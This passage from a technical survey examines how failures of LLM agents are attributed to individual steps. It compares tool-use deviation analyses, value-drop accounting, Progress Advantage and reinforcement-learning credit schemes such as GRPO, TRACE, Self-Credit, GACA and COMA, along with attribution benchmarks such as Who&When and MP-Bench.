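No gap was detectable through the first half of the run. Lee concludes that no single early choice decided these runs and that the failing agents drifted gradually from the usual path. A second analysis, of 35,045 pairs of consecutive tool calls, suggested that one departure made another more likely. After a call to a tool outside the usual set, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be outside it too, compared with a baseline rate of 18.1%.

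### Deviation as a cause or a symptom

Comparing attempts within pairs is a strength, but it does not establish that leaving the usual path causes failure. Random sampling made the attempts differ, and the choice of tools may not be the difference that mattered. For example, an agent may misread a file, and that error may both make the run fail and lead the agent to seek help from unusual tools. Lee acknowledges that such a hidden cause is possible and proposes testing for it by letting one copy of a run continue unchanged and pushing another back towards the usual tools.

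The timing is also uncertain. The 95% interval for the gap halfway through the run reaches 0.026, two-thirds of the final gap, so there may be a sizeable early difference. The measure is also weak at that stage. If the usual set has six tools, an agent that has used one tool scores 1/6 if the tool belongs to the set and 0 if it does not, so even a wrong start barely changes the score. The score also doesn't measure whether the agent uses a tool correctly. The agent in the cost-estimate run could open all the right price lists with the right tools, misread every one, and still get a perfect score.

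Most of the final gap appears in the last quarter of the run, when it grows from 0.015 to 0.039. This is when a successful agent saves its work and declares the task finished. An agent that is already stuck may never call the tools for these steps, in which case the failure itself lowers its adherence.

Lee's own illustration has this problem. The task was to create a milestone in a code repository, and the three usual tools fetched data, wrote a file and declared the task done. The successful run took six calls. The failed run began with the same five calls, then fetched a web page in the wrong format and made 32 more calls outside the usual set without ever writing the file. This looks more like one turning point at the sixth call than a gradual drift, although only a replay from that call could show which it was. The example also shows why it is difficult to compare runs at the same fraction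 of their length, since halfway through, the successful agent had made three calls and the failed one about 19.

Lee tried to test the alternative by treating the first unusual call as a possible turning point. The test requires runs that deviate early and runs that deviate late to look alike beforehand. They did not, so the result is hard to use as evidence for either side. Lee also found no relation between how early an agent first deviated and whether it succeeded. That counts against a decisive first deviation, but also against drift, because an agent that starts to drift earlier should have more time to go wrong.

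The 22.7-point effect is not evidence of a long build-up either. If each call depended only on the one before it, the extra chance of an unusual call would fall to about 5 points after two calls and 1 point after three. Unusual calls would then come in short bursts, such as when an agent uses one unusual tool for a small job that takes several calls. The effect was almost as large in successful runs (20.7 points) as in failed ones (24.7).

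### How early a failing run looks different

In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) tested whether a program could predict failure from the first part of a run. They cite Lee only in passing, but their data provide a useful check on Lee's work. They report AUROC, the chance that the program gives a failed run a higher risk score than a successful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

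Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that most published scores compare runs of different tasks, which makes predicting failure look easier than it is. In one example, an agent solved one software task in nine of ten runs and another in one of ten. A program given only these rates scores 0.9 across the 20 runs but cannot predict which attempts at either task will fail. They therefore compared successful and failed runs by the same model on the same task, as Lee did.

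In 63,657 coding runs of at least ten turns by three Llama models, the score rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. In 67,074 runs by a stronger model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, it stayed between 0.49 and 0.50 from the second turn to the twentieth. These results are consistent with Lee's claim that failing runs look much like successful ones at first. They fit gradual decline, but also a single late error or an early one that the program could not recognise. In another dataset covering 17 models, the more capable the model was, the harder its failures were to predict.

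Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also identify a practical problem with measuring progress as a fraction of the run, because nobody knows how long a run will be until it ends. When they rebuilt one published predictor, it scored 0.630 a quarter of the way through a run but only 0.566 at a fixed turn with a similar amount to read. Much of the difference came from information about the run's final length.

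This affects Lee's proposal to restart the lowest-adherence third of runs once they are 75% complete. An operator couldn't tell when a run had reached that point. Lee estimates that restarting would raise the success rate of these runs from 44.9% to 53.7%, assuming the new attempts follow the usual path as closely as successful runs do. But attempts in the mixed pairs succeeded about 49% of the time overall, so an ordinary restart would probably bring only about half that gain.

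Studies that look for the origin of a failure tend to find it early. In the 95 failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues examined, the first contributing fault appeared a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the visible failure followed after a median of another 67% of the run. These results are compatible with gradual decline, because their form required one origin for each failure and the last symptom often came at the end by definition. A fault can also enter early and do its damage slowly. Counting unusual tools or labeling the first fault cannot show whether the damage was sudden or gradual, since neither method measures the agent's remaining chance of success.

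### Crediting each step with its value drop

The state value at a point in a run is the probability that the agent will still succeed from there. An investigator can estimate it by replaying the run from that point many times without correcting anything. The value drop of a step is the state value before it minus the state value after it.

Let V₀ be the state value at the start, V₁ the value after step 1, and so on up to V_T at the end of a run of T steps. Adding up the drops gives:

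(V₀ − V₁) + (V₁ − V₂) + … + (V_T₋₁ − V_T) = V₀ − V_T

Adding up the drops in value across all the steps cancels every value except the first and last. A failed run ends with a value of 0, so its drops add up to V₀, the agent's chance of success at the start. A step that improves that chance has a negative drop. Ross and colleagues use the same kind of sum in their proof, where they let the expert take over one step later each time and add up the changes in cost.

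This method needs no list of errors, so it can also assign credit in a run where no single step looks wrong. The table compares the value drops with the Shapley values for the cost-estimate run, again assuming that each misreading has a 0.5 chance of recurring when the agent reruns that step.

| Step | Its error (thousand euros) | State value before | State value after | Value drop | Shapley value |
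|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.625 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.115 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.115 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.198 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.198 |

Both methods divide the same total of 0.625, apart from rounding. But the value drops reflect only the order in which the errors happened. The last error gets nothing because the running total had already passed the limit of 5 thousand euros. If the agent had made the four errors in reverse order, the drops would have been 0.25, 0.375, 0 and 0, and the two smallest errors would have received no credit.

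The drops also depend on the continuation rule. If every later step is correct, the value stays at 1 until step 3 and then falls to 0, so step 3 gets all the credit. If the agent always repeats its misreadings, the value is 0 from the start, so there is no drop to assign to any step. Value drops therefore describe how a particular agent lost the chance of success it had, and cannot explain a failure that was certain from the beginning. Like resampling, they also miss any error the agent makes every time.

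### Equal errors with unequal drops

The agent with three bugs to fix took six detours, but could take at most four without failing. Suppose it had six chances to take a detour and took each with probability 0.5.

| Detour | State value before | State value after | Value drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.891 | 0.813 | 0.078 |
| 2 | 0.813 | 0.688 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.688 | 0.5 | 0.188 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
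| 5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The table clearly shows the gradual decline, even though the run has no decisive error. The six detours were equally wasteful, but the fifth gets more than three times as much credit as the first because a value drop reflects how much was at stake when the agent acted. Knowing the stakes is useful to someone deciding when to interrupt a run, but a developer trying to reduce waste should treat all six detours as the same weakness.

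Blame is similarly uneven when a failure has two causes. In the double payment, suppose the purchasing and accounts agents each miss one duplicate in ten. The chance of avoiding a double payment starts at 0.99, then falls to 0.9 after the purchasing agent's approval and to 0 after the accounts agent's. The drops are 0.09 and 0.9, so the second agent gets ten times as much blame for the same mistake. In the grant application, the earlier error gets all the blame. If the agent never rechecks the registration number, entering it wrongly at step 3 reduces the chance of success to 0, so the expired certificate at step 7 gets no blame.

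A large drop also does not prove that the agent made an error, since the step includes the environment's response. Suppose an agent has time for one booking request, and the booking site fails one time in five. If the site fails, the state value falls from 0.8 to 0, although the request was correct. An investigator can separate the effect of the agent's decision from luck by sending the same request many times from the same point. The effect of the decision is the value before the request minus the average value afterwards. Here it is zero, so the whole drop is due to luck.

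### The cost of estimating small drops

Gradual losses are the hardest to measure because the drop in value at each step is small. If an agent succeeds in about half of 384 continuations from a given state, the 95% margin of error is about 0.05 either way. A drop is the difference between two such estimates, so its margin is larger, about 0.07. A measured drop of 0.06 is therefore within that margin, even with 384 continuations from each state. To detect a true drop of that size four times out of five, an investigator would need about 1,090 continuations from each state.

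Sampling 384 continuations from every state in a 40-step run takes nearly 315,000 steps, equivalent to 7,872 complete runs. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of sampling as infeasible at scale for agents, because their runs are long and some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be undone.

The total loss is much easier to estimate than its parts, so it makes sense to measure long stretches first. If the estimate for one state is too low by 0.05, the drop before it looks 0.05 too large and the drop after it 0.05 too small, and the two errors cancel in the sum. If the state value falls evenly from 0.9 to 0 over 40 steps, each step loses only 0.0225, but each block of ten steps loses 0.225. With about 80 continuations from the start of each block, an investigator would detect a loss of that size four times out of five. This takes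 about as many steps as 200 complete runs. The investigator can then divide any block with an unusually large loss into smaller ones.

Such a test can show that the decline was spread over the whole run without measuring any single step precisely. Searching for the steepest step is riskier. With 384 continuations per state, the largest of the 40 estimated drops in this example would typically be around 0.09, four times its true size, and a different step would have the largest estimated drop each time the investigator repeated the test.

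### Progress Advantage and the steepest drop

Oh and colleagues propose a score called Progress Advantage that needs no continuations. It uses two versions of a language model, one from before reinforcement learning and one from after it. Training of this kind makes actions that lead to success more likely, so a change in an action's probability contains information about its worth. For an action a in a situation s, the score is:

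A(s, a) = β × ln[π(a|s) / π₀(a|s)]

Here π is the trained model's probability for the action, π₀ is the earlier model's, and β sets how strongly training penalised moving away from the earlier model. The calculation gives a score for each token, which Oh and colleagues combine into scores for steps and runs.

They prove that if training has reached its optimum, this score equals the action's advantage, which is the expected result after the action minus the expected result before it. This is the part of a value drop due to the decision, with the sign reversed and measured on the scale of the training objective. Their equations imply that if the environment involves no chance, the scores in a failed run add up to the negative of the initial value. If chance is involved, the sum leaves out changes in value due to luck.

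The proof describes an ideal case, and Oh and colleagues say they cannot check how close published models are to the optimum. Developers also seldom release the exact version from which reinforcement learning started. The scoring model may also differ from the agent. For example, GPT-4o agents produced many of the Who&When runs, but GPT-4o's weights are not public, so the scores for those runs reflect another model's values and tendencies.

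The score does help identify which individual runs succeed. When Oh and colleagues used it instead of random choice to pick one of eight attempts at the same task, the average success rate over four benchmarks rose from 33.1% to 38.8% for Gemma4-4B and from 54.7% to 62.1% for Qwen3.5-9B. They also used it to predict success on airline customer-service tasks, with AUROCs from 0.720 to 0.865 for four models. This is weaker evidence because each model made only one attempt per task, so the score may partly reflect which tasks were hard.

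To attribute failures in Who&When, Oh and colleagues name the single step with the lowest score. This suits a dataset with one label per run, and on the hand-built team's runs the method performed nearly as well as AgenTracer, which Zhang and colleagues trained for the purpose. But keeping only the lowest score discards information about how the loss accumulated. If the scores matched the true value drops in the run with six detours, the fourth and fifth detours would tie for the lowest, and naming either one would leave out 72% of the loss. In the cost-estimate run, steps 2 and 3 would tie, and naming one would leave out 60%. The method already scores every step, so an investigator can report all the scores without further scoring and see whether the loss was concentrated in one step or spread over many.

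## Using step credit to train agents

Once each step of a run has a score, a developer can use the scores to train the agent. Unlike shares of responsibility, the scores don't have to add up to a fixed total. But a harmful step must get a lower score than the alternatives, or the agent won't learn to avoid it.

### Training on a final reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts tasks, gets a reward for each attempt, and adjusts its model so that actions from better attempts become more likely. The size of the adjustment depends on the advantage, which is how much better an attempt went than expected. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method for language models, estimates what to expect from other attempts at the same task. It runs the agent G times and gives run i the advantage:

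A(i) = R(i) − (R(1) + … + R(G)) / G

GRPO computes an advantage A(i) for each run i by subtracting the group's mean reward from the run's final reward R, which is often 1 for success and 0 for failure. Many versions also divide the result by the standard deviation of the rewards. GRPO then applies A(i) to everything the agent wrote in run i. Without the division, if six of ten runs succeed, every step of a successful run gets 0.4 and every step of a failed run gets −0.6. If all ten fail, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from them.

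### A failed run with two root errors

Suppose a customer emails a shop to ask how much they have spent this year, and an agent looks it up. The agent finds two customers with the same name and opens the wrong account, although its email address does not match the sender's. It ignores a warning about the address and adds up the wrong person's orders. At step 6 it notices the mistake and opens the right account, but at step 7 it selects last year's orders. The list shows amounts without dates, so the remaining steps are reasonable, but the agent sends the customer the wrong total.

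Steps 3 and 7 are root errors, and steps 4 and 5 inherit the error from step 3. The agent repaired that first error, so correcting step 7 alone would have made the run succeed.

This run was one of ten in a GRPO group. Eight others opened the right account immediately; six succeeded and two chose the wrong year. The tenth run opened the wrong account and never left it. Suppose the agent's true chance of success is 0.6 at the start, falls to 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 after steps 3, 4 and 5, and rises to 0.7 once it reaches the right account.

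The table compares four ways to assign credit:

- Equal credit gives every step the run's advantage.
- First-error credit marks steps as good until the first error, marks that error as bad, and ignores the rest.
- Value change is the chance of success after a step minus the chance before it, so it is a value drop with the sign reversed.
- Same-state comparison takes the average result of the runs that chose this action and subtracts the average for all runs that reached the same state.

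| Step | Equal credit | First-error credit | Value change | Same-state comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reads the email | −0.6 | Good | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Searches for the customer | −0.6 | Good | 0 | 0 |
| 3. Opens the wrong account | −0.6 | Bad | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| 4. Ignores the warning | −0.6 | None | −0.1 | 0 |
| 5. Adds up the wrong orders | −0.6 | None | −0.05 | 0 |
| 6. Opens the right account | −0.6 | None | +0.65 | 0 |
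| 7. Selects last year's orders | −0.6 | None | −0.7 | −0.67 |
| 8 to 10. Adds up, writes, sends | −0.6 | None | 0 | 0 |

Equal credit penalises the recovery at step 6 as heavily as the two root errors, but over many runs the recovery receives more credit on average than staying in the wrong account. An agent that goes back to the right account succeeds 70% of the time, so the recovery receives 0.7 × 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.1 on average, while staying in the wrong account receives −0.6. An agent can therefore learn both lessons from equal credit eventually, but it needs many runs because few of them reach this situation. In experiments that Zhang describes, agents trained on equal credit instead fell into an "echo trap", in which they kept repeating the same actions.

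At first, first-error credit teaches the agent only to avoid the error at step 3. Training will target the second root error later, because once the agent reliably opens the right account, choosing the wrong year becomes the first error in the runs that still fail. But this scheme can never teach recovery, because recovery always comes after an error. Some methods go further and mark every step after the first error as invalid. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) points out that this unfairly penalises attempts at repair.

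Of the four, the agent can learn both lessons from this run only with value change. Value change also gives the agent no reason to make a mistake to earn credit for fixing it, because the changes from step 3 to step 6 add up to 0.1, the same amount the agent would have earned by opening the right account at once.

Same-state comparison penalises both root errors but gives the recovery no credit, because neither run that entered the wrong account succeeded. It can teach recovery only if at least one run in the group recovers and then succeeds.

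### Families of methods

Zhang's survey covers 69 papers published between January 2024 and July 2026, of which 56 propose a method whose main purpose is to assign credit. It classifies them by the unit that receives credit, from single tokens to whole agents, and by how they calculate the credit.

Several methods estimate how each step changes the expected result. VinePPO samples continuations from points within a solution and averages their results. This is resource-intensive for agents that use tools, so AgentPRM trains a second model to predict the eventual result from each step, and reports using training data eight times as efficiently as the sampling approach. Other methods use a language model to judge each step, calculate Shapley values, or measure how much a turn raises the estimated chance of success. Group-in-Group Policy Optimization (GiGPO) extends GRPO by comparing actions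 taken from the same state.

Zhang also treats process reward models, which score individual steps, as a form of credit assignment. One of them, PURE, values a point in a solution by the lowest later step score instead of the sum of later scores. This prevents many high-scoring steps from offsetting an error. But it suits failures with one bad step better than accumulated ones, because six small losses count no more than the largest of them.

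### TRACE

Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, estimate progress without sampling continuations or training a second model. They keep a frozen copy of the agent's model from before training. After each tool call, they give this copy the run so far and measure how likely it is to produce the right answer. Let ℓ(k) be the average log-probability of the answer's tokens after k tool calls, and let d(k) = −ℓ(k) + ε be the remaining gap, where ε is a small constant. The credit for the next call is:

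δ(k) = ln[d(k) / d(k+1)]

A call that halves the gap gets a credit of ln 2 (about 0.69), whether the gap shrinks from 4 to 2 or from 2 to 1. As with value drops, the total credit depends only on the first and last values, so an agent cannot get more credit by adding useless calls.

A search often helps only when the agent opens one of the results. Tao and colleagues therefore give each call a weighted average of its own credit and that of the next two calls, with weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.64. They add a fifth of this average to the GRPO advantage and give the last few calls extra credit based on the final outcome.

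Two Qwen3 models were trained to search a fixed collection of documents, then tested on four sets of research questions. The table gives their accuracy in per cent.

| Model and training | BrowseComp-Plus | Average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, untrained | 7.2 | 13.4 |
| 4B, GRPO | 30.0 | 29.5 |
| 4B, TRACE | 35.6 | 34.0 |
| 30B, untrained | 8.4 | 16.7 |
| 30B, GRPO | 36.4 | 32.5 |
| 30B, TRACE | 42.6 | 38.1 |

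Most of the improvement over the untrained models comes from GRPO, and TRACE adds about five points. The controlled comparisons used single training runs, so small differences between settings may be due to chance. TRACE needs a short, known answer, and Tao and colleagues doubt that it would work as well for a long code patch.

Looking ahead causes a problem when errors and recoveries are close together. If the same weights are applied to the value changes in the customer's run, step 4 gets a credit of +0.11, even though the agent ignored a warning there, because the average includes the recovery two steps later. The recovery gets only +0.04 because its average includes the second root error. In Tao and colleagues' tests, the longest look-ahead lowered accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus to 28.9%, below GRPO's 30.0%. They suggest that credit from loosely related later turns added noise.

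The small weight on turn credit also limits what the agent can learn from a failed run. If GRPO divides by the standard deviation, each step of the customer's run starts at about −1.2. A fifth of one turn's credit will rarely outweigh that, so a useful turn in such a run usually just gets a smaller penalty. The method helps more when every run in a group fails, because the GRPO part is then zero and the turn credit is the only signal.

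TRACE measures whether the agent has found the evidence, not whether it uses the evidence correctly. In the Harrow Street run, the browsing agent opened a table with the right closure year but copied the year from another row. The table would probably have raised the probability that the frozen model assigned to the right answer, so the agent could have earned a reward at the same step where it made the error.

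### Self-Credit

In *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026), the agent identifies its own important turns. When the run grows too long for the model's context, the agent writes a summary to replace the earlier text and cites the turns that supplied critical evidence. The training program then looks for similar turns in other runs of the same question, such as searches that returned many of the same documents.

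In a successful run, a cited turn gets extra credit. It gets more if at least two successful runs and no failed ones cite a similar turn, but the extra credit disappears if a failed run also cites a similar turn. In a failed run, a cited turn gets a larger penalty if at least two failed runs and no successful ones cite a similar turn.

On BrowseComp-Plus, this raised accuracy to 47.0% for Qwen3-32B and 40.6% for Qwen3-8B, compared with 33.3% and 27.7% for GRPO. Part of that gain may come from the summaries, so a better comparison is the baseline that used summaries without turn-level credit, which reached 36.9% and 32.1%. The results are averages over three training runs, but the test had only 83 questions, so the larger model's 5.6-point lead over the strongest baseline amounts to about five questions.

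The larger penalties for repeated failures mattered most. Without them, accuracy fell to 34.9% for the larger model and 26.5% for the smaller one. The smaller model searched too much and failed to settle on an answer. Yin and colleagues think the extra credit for cited turns encouraged this.

Self-Credit changes the size of a step's credit but never its sign, so it cannot reward a recovery in a run that later fails. Yin and colleagues also assume that turns contribute independently to the outcome, which is not true of a joint-cause failure. Suppose a run fails only when two particular searches both mislead the agent. Each search will also appear without the other in successful runs. If the agent cites that search in those runs, the method treats the evidence as mixed and adds no penalty for the search in the failed run.

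### Mixing run-level and step-level credit

A comparison with runs that reached the same state is more specific than equal credit, but it often relies on only a few runs. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces GACA, which combines the two:

credit = (1 − λ) × run-level advantage + λ × step-level advantage

The weight λ depends on how improbable the agent's response was compared with the average for that run. It is 0.75 for an average response and reaches 1 for a response twice as surprising. With the table's figures and an average λ for both steps, the recovery at step 6 gets −0.15 and the second root error gets about −0.65. If going back was a surprising choice for the agent, λ could reach 1 and the penalty on the recovery would disappear.

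On the household tasks of ALFWorld, a 1.5-billion-parameter model succeeded 96.9% of the time with adaptive weights. It reached 85.9% with run-level credit only, 84.6% with step-level credit only, and 93.1% with the best fixed mixture. Shuffling the weights among the steps of each run lowered success to 88.5%, which is good evidence that it matters which steps get which weight. But the main result comes from one trained model, tested three times, and the figures for competing methods come from other papers.

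In a separate test, the agent was more likely to act differently when asked again at steps with higher surprise scores. A high score therefore indicates that the agent was undecided, not necessarily that it was wrong. If the agent always selects last year's orders, its choice will not be surprising and no run in the group will show a better alternative, so neither kind of credit can teach it to avoid the error.

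Two runs can also reach the same screen after different histories. At step 7, the agent sees the same account page as the runs that opened the right account immediately, but it has a wrong total in its context. *Contextual Credit Policy Optimization* (Han, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives more weight to runs with similar histories and adds credit for the change in estimated value over the next two steps. The method outperformed GRPO by up to 21.6 percentage points on ALFWorld and 18.5 on WebShop, a simulated online shop. Treating all matching runs equally lowered success by 3.7 points on ALFWorld and 2.6 on WebShop.

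### Difference rewards and COMA

When several agents share a reward, each agent's result also depends on what the others did. *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* explains that an agent in a large group may be unable to detect its own effect on the total. The solution is a difference reward:

D(i) = G(what happened) − G(the same, with agent i's action replaced)

Here G is the team's reward. Subtracting the second term removes much of the noise from the other agents' actions. The replacement can be a fixed default action, and this version is called the Wonderful Life Utility. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* also describes the Aristocrat Utility, which compares the agent's action with its average action and is harder to calculate.

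A difference reward is also what *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* calls "factored", meaning that whenever an agent raises its own reward, the whole system benefits. This is because the second term in the formula does not depend on what agent i actually did.

Calculating a difference reward requires knowing what would have happened with the replacement. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2017) avoids extra simulations with a method called COMA. During training, a single critic model learns to predict the team's result from the overall situation and everyone's actions. An agent's credit is the predicted result for the actions taken, minus the average prediction over all the actions that agent could have chosen. The average weights each action by how likely the agent was to choose it, and keeps the other agents' actions fixed. *An Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent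 Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that subtracting this average doesn't bias training, because it doesn't depend on the action the agent chose.

Both methods count a failure with joint causes more than once because they calculate each agent's credit with the other agent's error held fixed. Correcting one error at a time does the same. In the double payment, suppose the team's reward is −1 if the company pays twice and 0 otherwise. Each agent's difference reward is then −1, for a total of −2. With COMA, if each agent misses one duplicate in ten and the critic is accurate, each gets −1 − (−0.1) = −0.9, for a total of −1.8.

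This would be a serious fault in a scheme for dividing costs, but it does little harm in training, because each agent adjusts its own behaviour and each could have prevented the payment.

Redundant-cause failures are a bigger problem. If two different agents had made the two errors in the grant application, both would get a credit of zero. An agent learns from its error only in runs where the other agent gets its part right. If each agent errs nine times in ten, that happens in only a tenth of runs.

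### A Shapley-based proposal for teams

The Shapley value avoids both problems by dividing a fixed total between the agents. Yang and colleagues propose using it to train teams of language models, but only on successful runs. They estimate each agent's share by replaying the run with some of the agents replaced by a fixed baseline. A judge then labels each message +1, 0 or −1, according to whether it fits the direction of that agent's overall contribution. If an agent has a share φ and sent k messages, a message with label s gets:

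r = φ × [1/k + λ(s − average label)]

λ sets how much the labels affect the split. Suppose an agent with a share of 0.6 sent three messages, labelled +1, 0 and −1. With λ = 0.25, the messages get 0.35, 0.20 and 0.05, which add up to 0.6.

A failed run has a total of zero to divide, so Yang and colleagues argue that Shapley shares would offer little guidance. Their method instead looks for the first harmful message and pairs it with a better alternative that the agent can learn to prefer. A second judge marks later messages that help the team recover, so that training does not penalize them.

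The binary search for the first error is a weak point. It repeatedly checks whether the run is still on track at a midpoint and discards half of the remaining steps. In the customer's run, a check after step 5 would show the agent off track and lead back to step 3. A check after step 6 would show it on track again and lead to step 7. The search therefore builds a training pair for only one of the two root errors, and which one depends on the steps it checks.

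Yang and colleagues present a theoretical framework and leave testing it to future work. Researchers have tested a related method, SHARP, which combines the team's reward with Shapley-style credit for each agent and a score for tool use. Zhang reports that SHARP improved on other multi-agent methods by an average of 14.1% in its developers' tests. Those tests did not evaluate how Yang and colleagues' framework treats failures.

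### Evidence about where the credit falls

Researchers mostly judge these methods by how often the trained agent succeeds. Success is what developers want, but it does not show that the method credited the right steps. The agent may have improved because training encouraged longer searches or more varied behaviour. With TRACE, for example, runs grew longer earlier in training than with GRPO.

GiGPO's results depend heavily on the task. On ALFWorld, it raised a small model's success rate from 72.8% with GRPO to 86.7%. In Tao and colleagues' web-research tests, it did worse than GRPO on average with both models. Yin and colleagues found that it helped the larger Qwen3 model on BrowseComp-Plus but not the smaller one. They also found that a third model scored 13.3% on GAIA with GiGPO, compared with 34.3% with GRPO. A plausible reason is that agents return to identical states much more often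 in ALFWorld's household tasks than in web searches.

In one of the few direct checks, Yin and colleagues compared the turns that the agent cited with those that a stronger language model judged important. They measured agreement with the F1 score, which combines the share of cited turns that were important with the share of important turns that were cited. For the larger model, Self-Credit scored 71.7%, compared with 60.1% for citing every turn and 44.7% for citing turns at random. This shows that the agent can recognise many of its useful turns. It does not test whether training penalises the right errors, and the reference labels are also a model's judgement.

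In the survey, Zhang found no standard benchmark for comparing credit assignment methods, and the papers differ too much in their models, data and computing budgets to rank the methods fairly. Only ten of the 42 papers Zhang examined in detail reported repeated training runs. Zhang proposes building tasks with known decision points. At each point, researchers could restore the run, try different actions, and compare each action's measured effect with the credit a method gave it.

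## Checking whether an attribution is right

Nobody has measured the effect of every decision in most failed runs, so researchers check attributions indirectly. They can compare an attribution with the judgement of people who read the log, and agreement shows that the attribution is plausible. They can also plant an error in a successful run, and a method that finds it can recognise errors of that kind. Or they can repair the named step, and if the run then succeeds, a change at that step was enough to save it. A method can pass any of these tests and still miss a second cause.

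### Agreement with human readers

The annotators of Who&When discussed their doubtful labels until they agreed, so the final labels don't show how often independent readers differ. Yeonjun In and colleagues kept their experts' disagreements, including over whether agents should have searched the web before writing code. Their dataset, MP-Bench, has 289 runs. A hand-built team produced 169 of them, averaging 33 steps, and automatically generated teams produced the other 120, averaging eight. Three experts separately judged every step, which took about 346 hours in total.

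All three experts marked 16.2% of the steps that at least one of them marked, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%. These shares imply that when one expert marked a step, another expert marked it too only about 48% of the time. In and colleagues rank the steps by the share of experts who marked them, rather than settling on one label, and advise developers to start with the highest-ranked steps.

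MP-Bench's ranking gives a developer a sensible reading order, but it measures how many experts recognised a mistake, not how much the mistake contributed to the failure. The experts were asked to mark each action as correct or incorrect, including every repetition of the same mistake, but not to judge whether correcting the step would have saved the run. An obvious error that the agents later repaired could therefore rank above a decisive error that only one expert noticed. This makes MP-Bench closer to a test of whether a method can list a run's errors than of whether it can identify the error that caused the failure.

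Readers also disagree when they look for one decisive step. In *LONGRCA BENCH*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked 22 computer-science students to find the earliest decisive error that the agents never repaired. The 1,140 failed runs in the final dataset average 156 steps. In 310 pairs of independent labels for the same run, the students chose the same step 40.3% of the time and were more than 20 steps apart 38.1% of the time. The best automated method matched the final labels in 24.1% of runs. That result looks less poor when compared with the students' agreement, but the two figures are not strictly comparable because experts settled the disagreements before the final labels.

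Datasets also differ in which error they label, so an attribution that is right in one can be wrong in another. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) labels the point at which failure becomes inevitable. Suppose one agent invents a fact, and two steps later a checking agent approves it. Chen and colleagues attribute the failure to the checking agent, because the run was recoverable until then. The students' instructions would lead them to label the invented fact instead, because nobody repaired it.

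Poor logs also make the labels less reliable. Chen and colleagues estimate that for at least 21% of the failures in Who&When, developers cannot reliably attribute the failure from the logs, which record what the agents wrote but not the inputs they received. A content filter also crashed 26 of the 58 runs by the hand-built team. When Chen and colleagues removed the inputs and system descriptions from their own logs, the accuracy of one automated method fell from 30% to 17%.

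### Whether the single label explains low scores

When Zhang, Yin and colleagues introduced Who&When in 2025, their best method found the labelled step in only 14.2% of runs. According to In and colleagues, such results come largely from requiring a single answer for failures that have several reasonable ones.

In their test, each model read a log three times and listed the errors each time, and the researchers ranked the steps by how many of the three lists included them. They compared this ranking with the experts' ranking using nDCG, a score that gives more credit for placing steps that many experts marked near the top and equals 1 for a perfect ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on the hand-built team's runs and 0.79 on the others, compared with 0.13 and 0.31 for a random ranking.

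These models clearly do better than chance, but the scores do not establish the claim. Unlike exact step accuracy, nDCG gives partial credit, so a model would look better under nDCG even if it understood failures no better. nDCG also does not penalise extra steps at the end of a list. A fairer test would score the same answers to the same runs with both metrics.

Sampling varied answers to capture different perspectives, which In and colleagues also recommend, made little difference. At temperature zero, where a model gives nearly the same answer each time, Claude scored 0.587 over all runs, compared with 0.592 at the most varied setting. GPT-5.1 scored 0.552 at both. Only the smallest model, Qwen3-8B, did clearly worse without the variation.

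Ma and colleagues' results support the claim better. They re-read 29 Who&When failures and considered the label uncertain in 14. GPT-5 found the labelled step in 53% of the 15 clear cases and 7% of the uncertain ones, and GPT-4o found it in 44% and 24%. Disputed labels do seem to make models look worse, but the samples are small. Ma and colleagues also began to suspect the labels while comparing them with the models' answers, which may have influenced how they sorted the cases.

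The same researchers traced some of the low scores to a simpler cause, the model's prompt. When they numbered the steps in the log and reminded the model of the annotators' instructions, GPT-4o's accuracy on the hand-built team's runs rose from 6% to 24%, with the labels unchanged.

By late 2026, accuracy on Who&When had risen much further. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* introduced EMFA, which traces how errors spread and then asks a language model which correction would have prevented the failure, without replaying the run. In *RECAST*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on a language model's internal activity as it reads each step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* also tested recent models with a plain prompt. Its percentages imply that it used 91 of the runs. The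 table gives the share of runs in which each method found the labelled step.

| Method | Generated teams | Hand-built team | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMFA, using GPT-4o | 50.0% | 32.8% | 44.6% |
| ReCast | 45.4% | 33.3% | 41.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, plain prompt | 52.4% | 35.7% | 47.3% |
| DeFA, using GLM-5.2 | not reported | not reported | 52.7% |

All of these methods still give one answer per run, and the labels are the same as in 2025. About 45% of the gap between 14.2% and 100% has closed anyway, so the single-answer format cannot account for the whole gap. The format and the uncertain labels could still account for much of what remains.

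Exact accuracy also counts many near misses as errors. GLM-5.2 with a plain prompt found the exact step in 17.9% of runs but came within three steps in 68.5%. *DeFA* reports 52.7% and 71.7% for its own method, so its advantage is mostly in choosing the right step among neighbouring ones. This precision matters when neighbouring steps belong to different agents, such as one that gave a bad instruction and one that carried it out. A developer who reads the surrounding steps anyway would benefit less.

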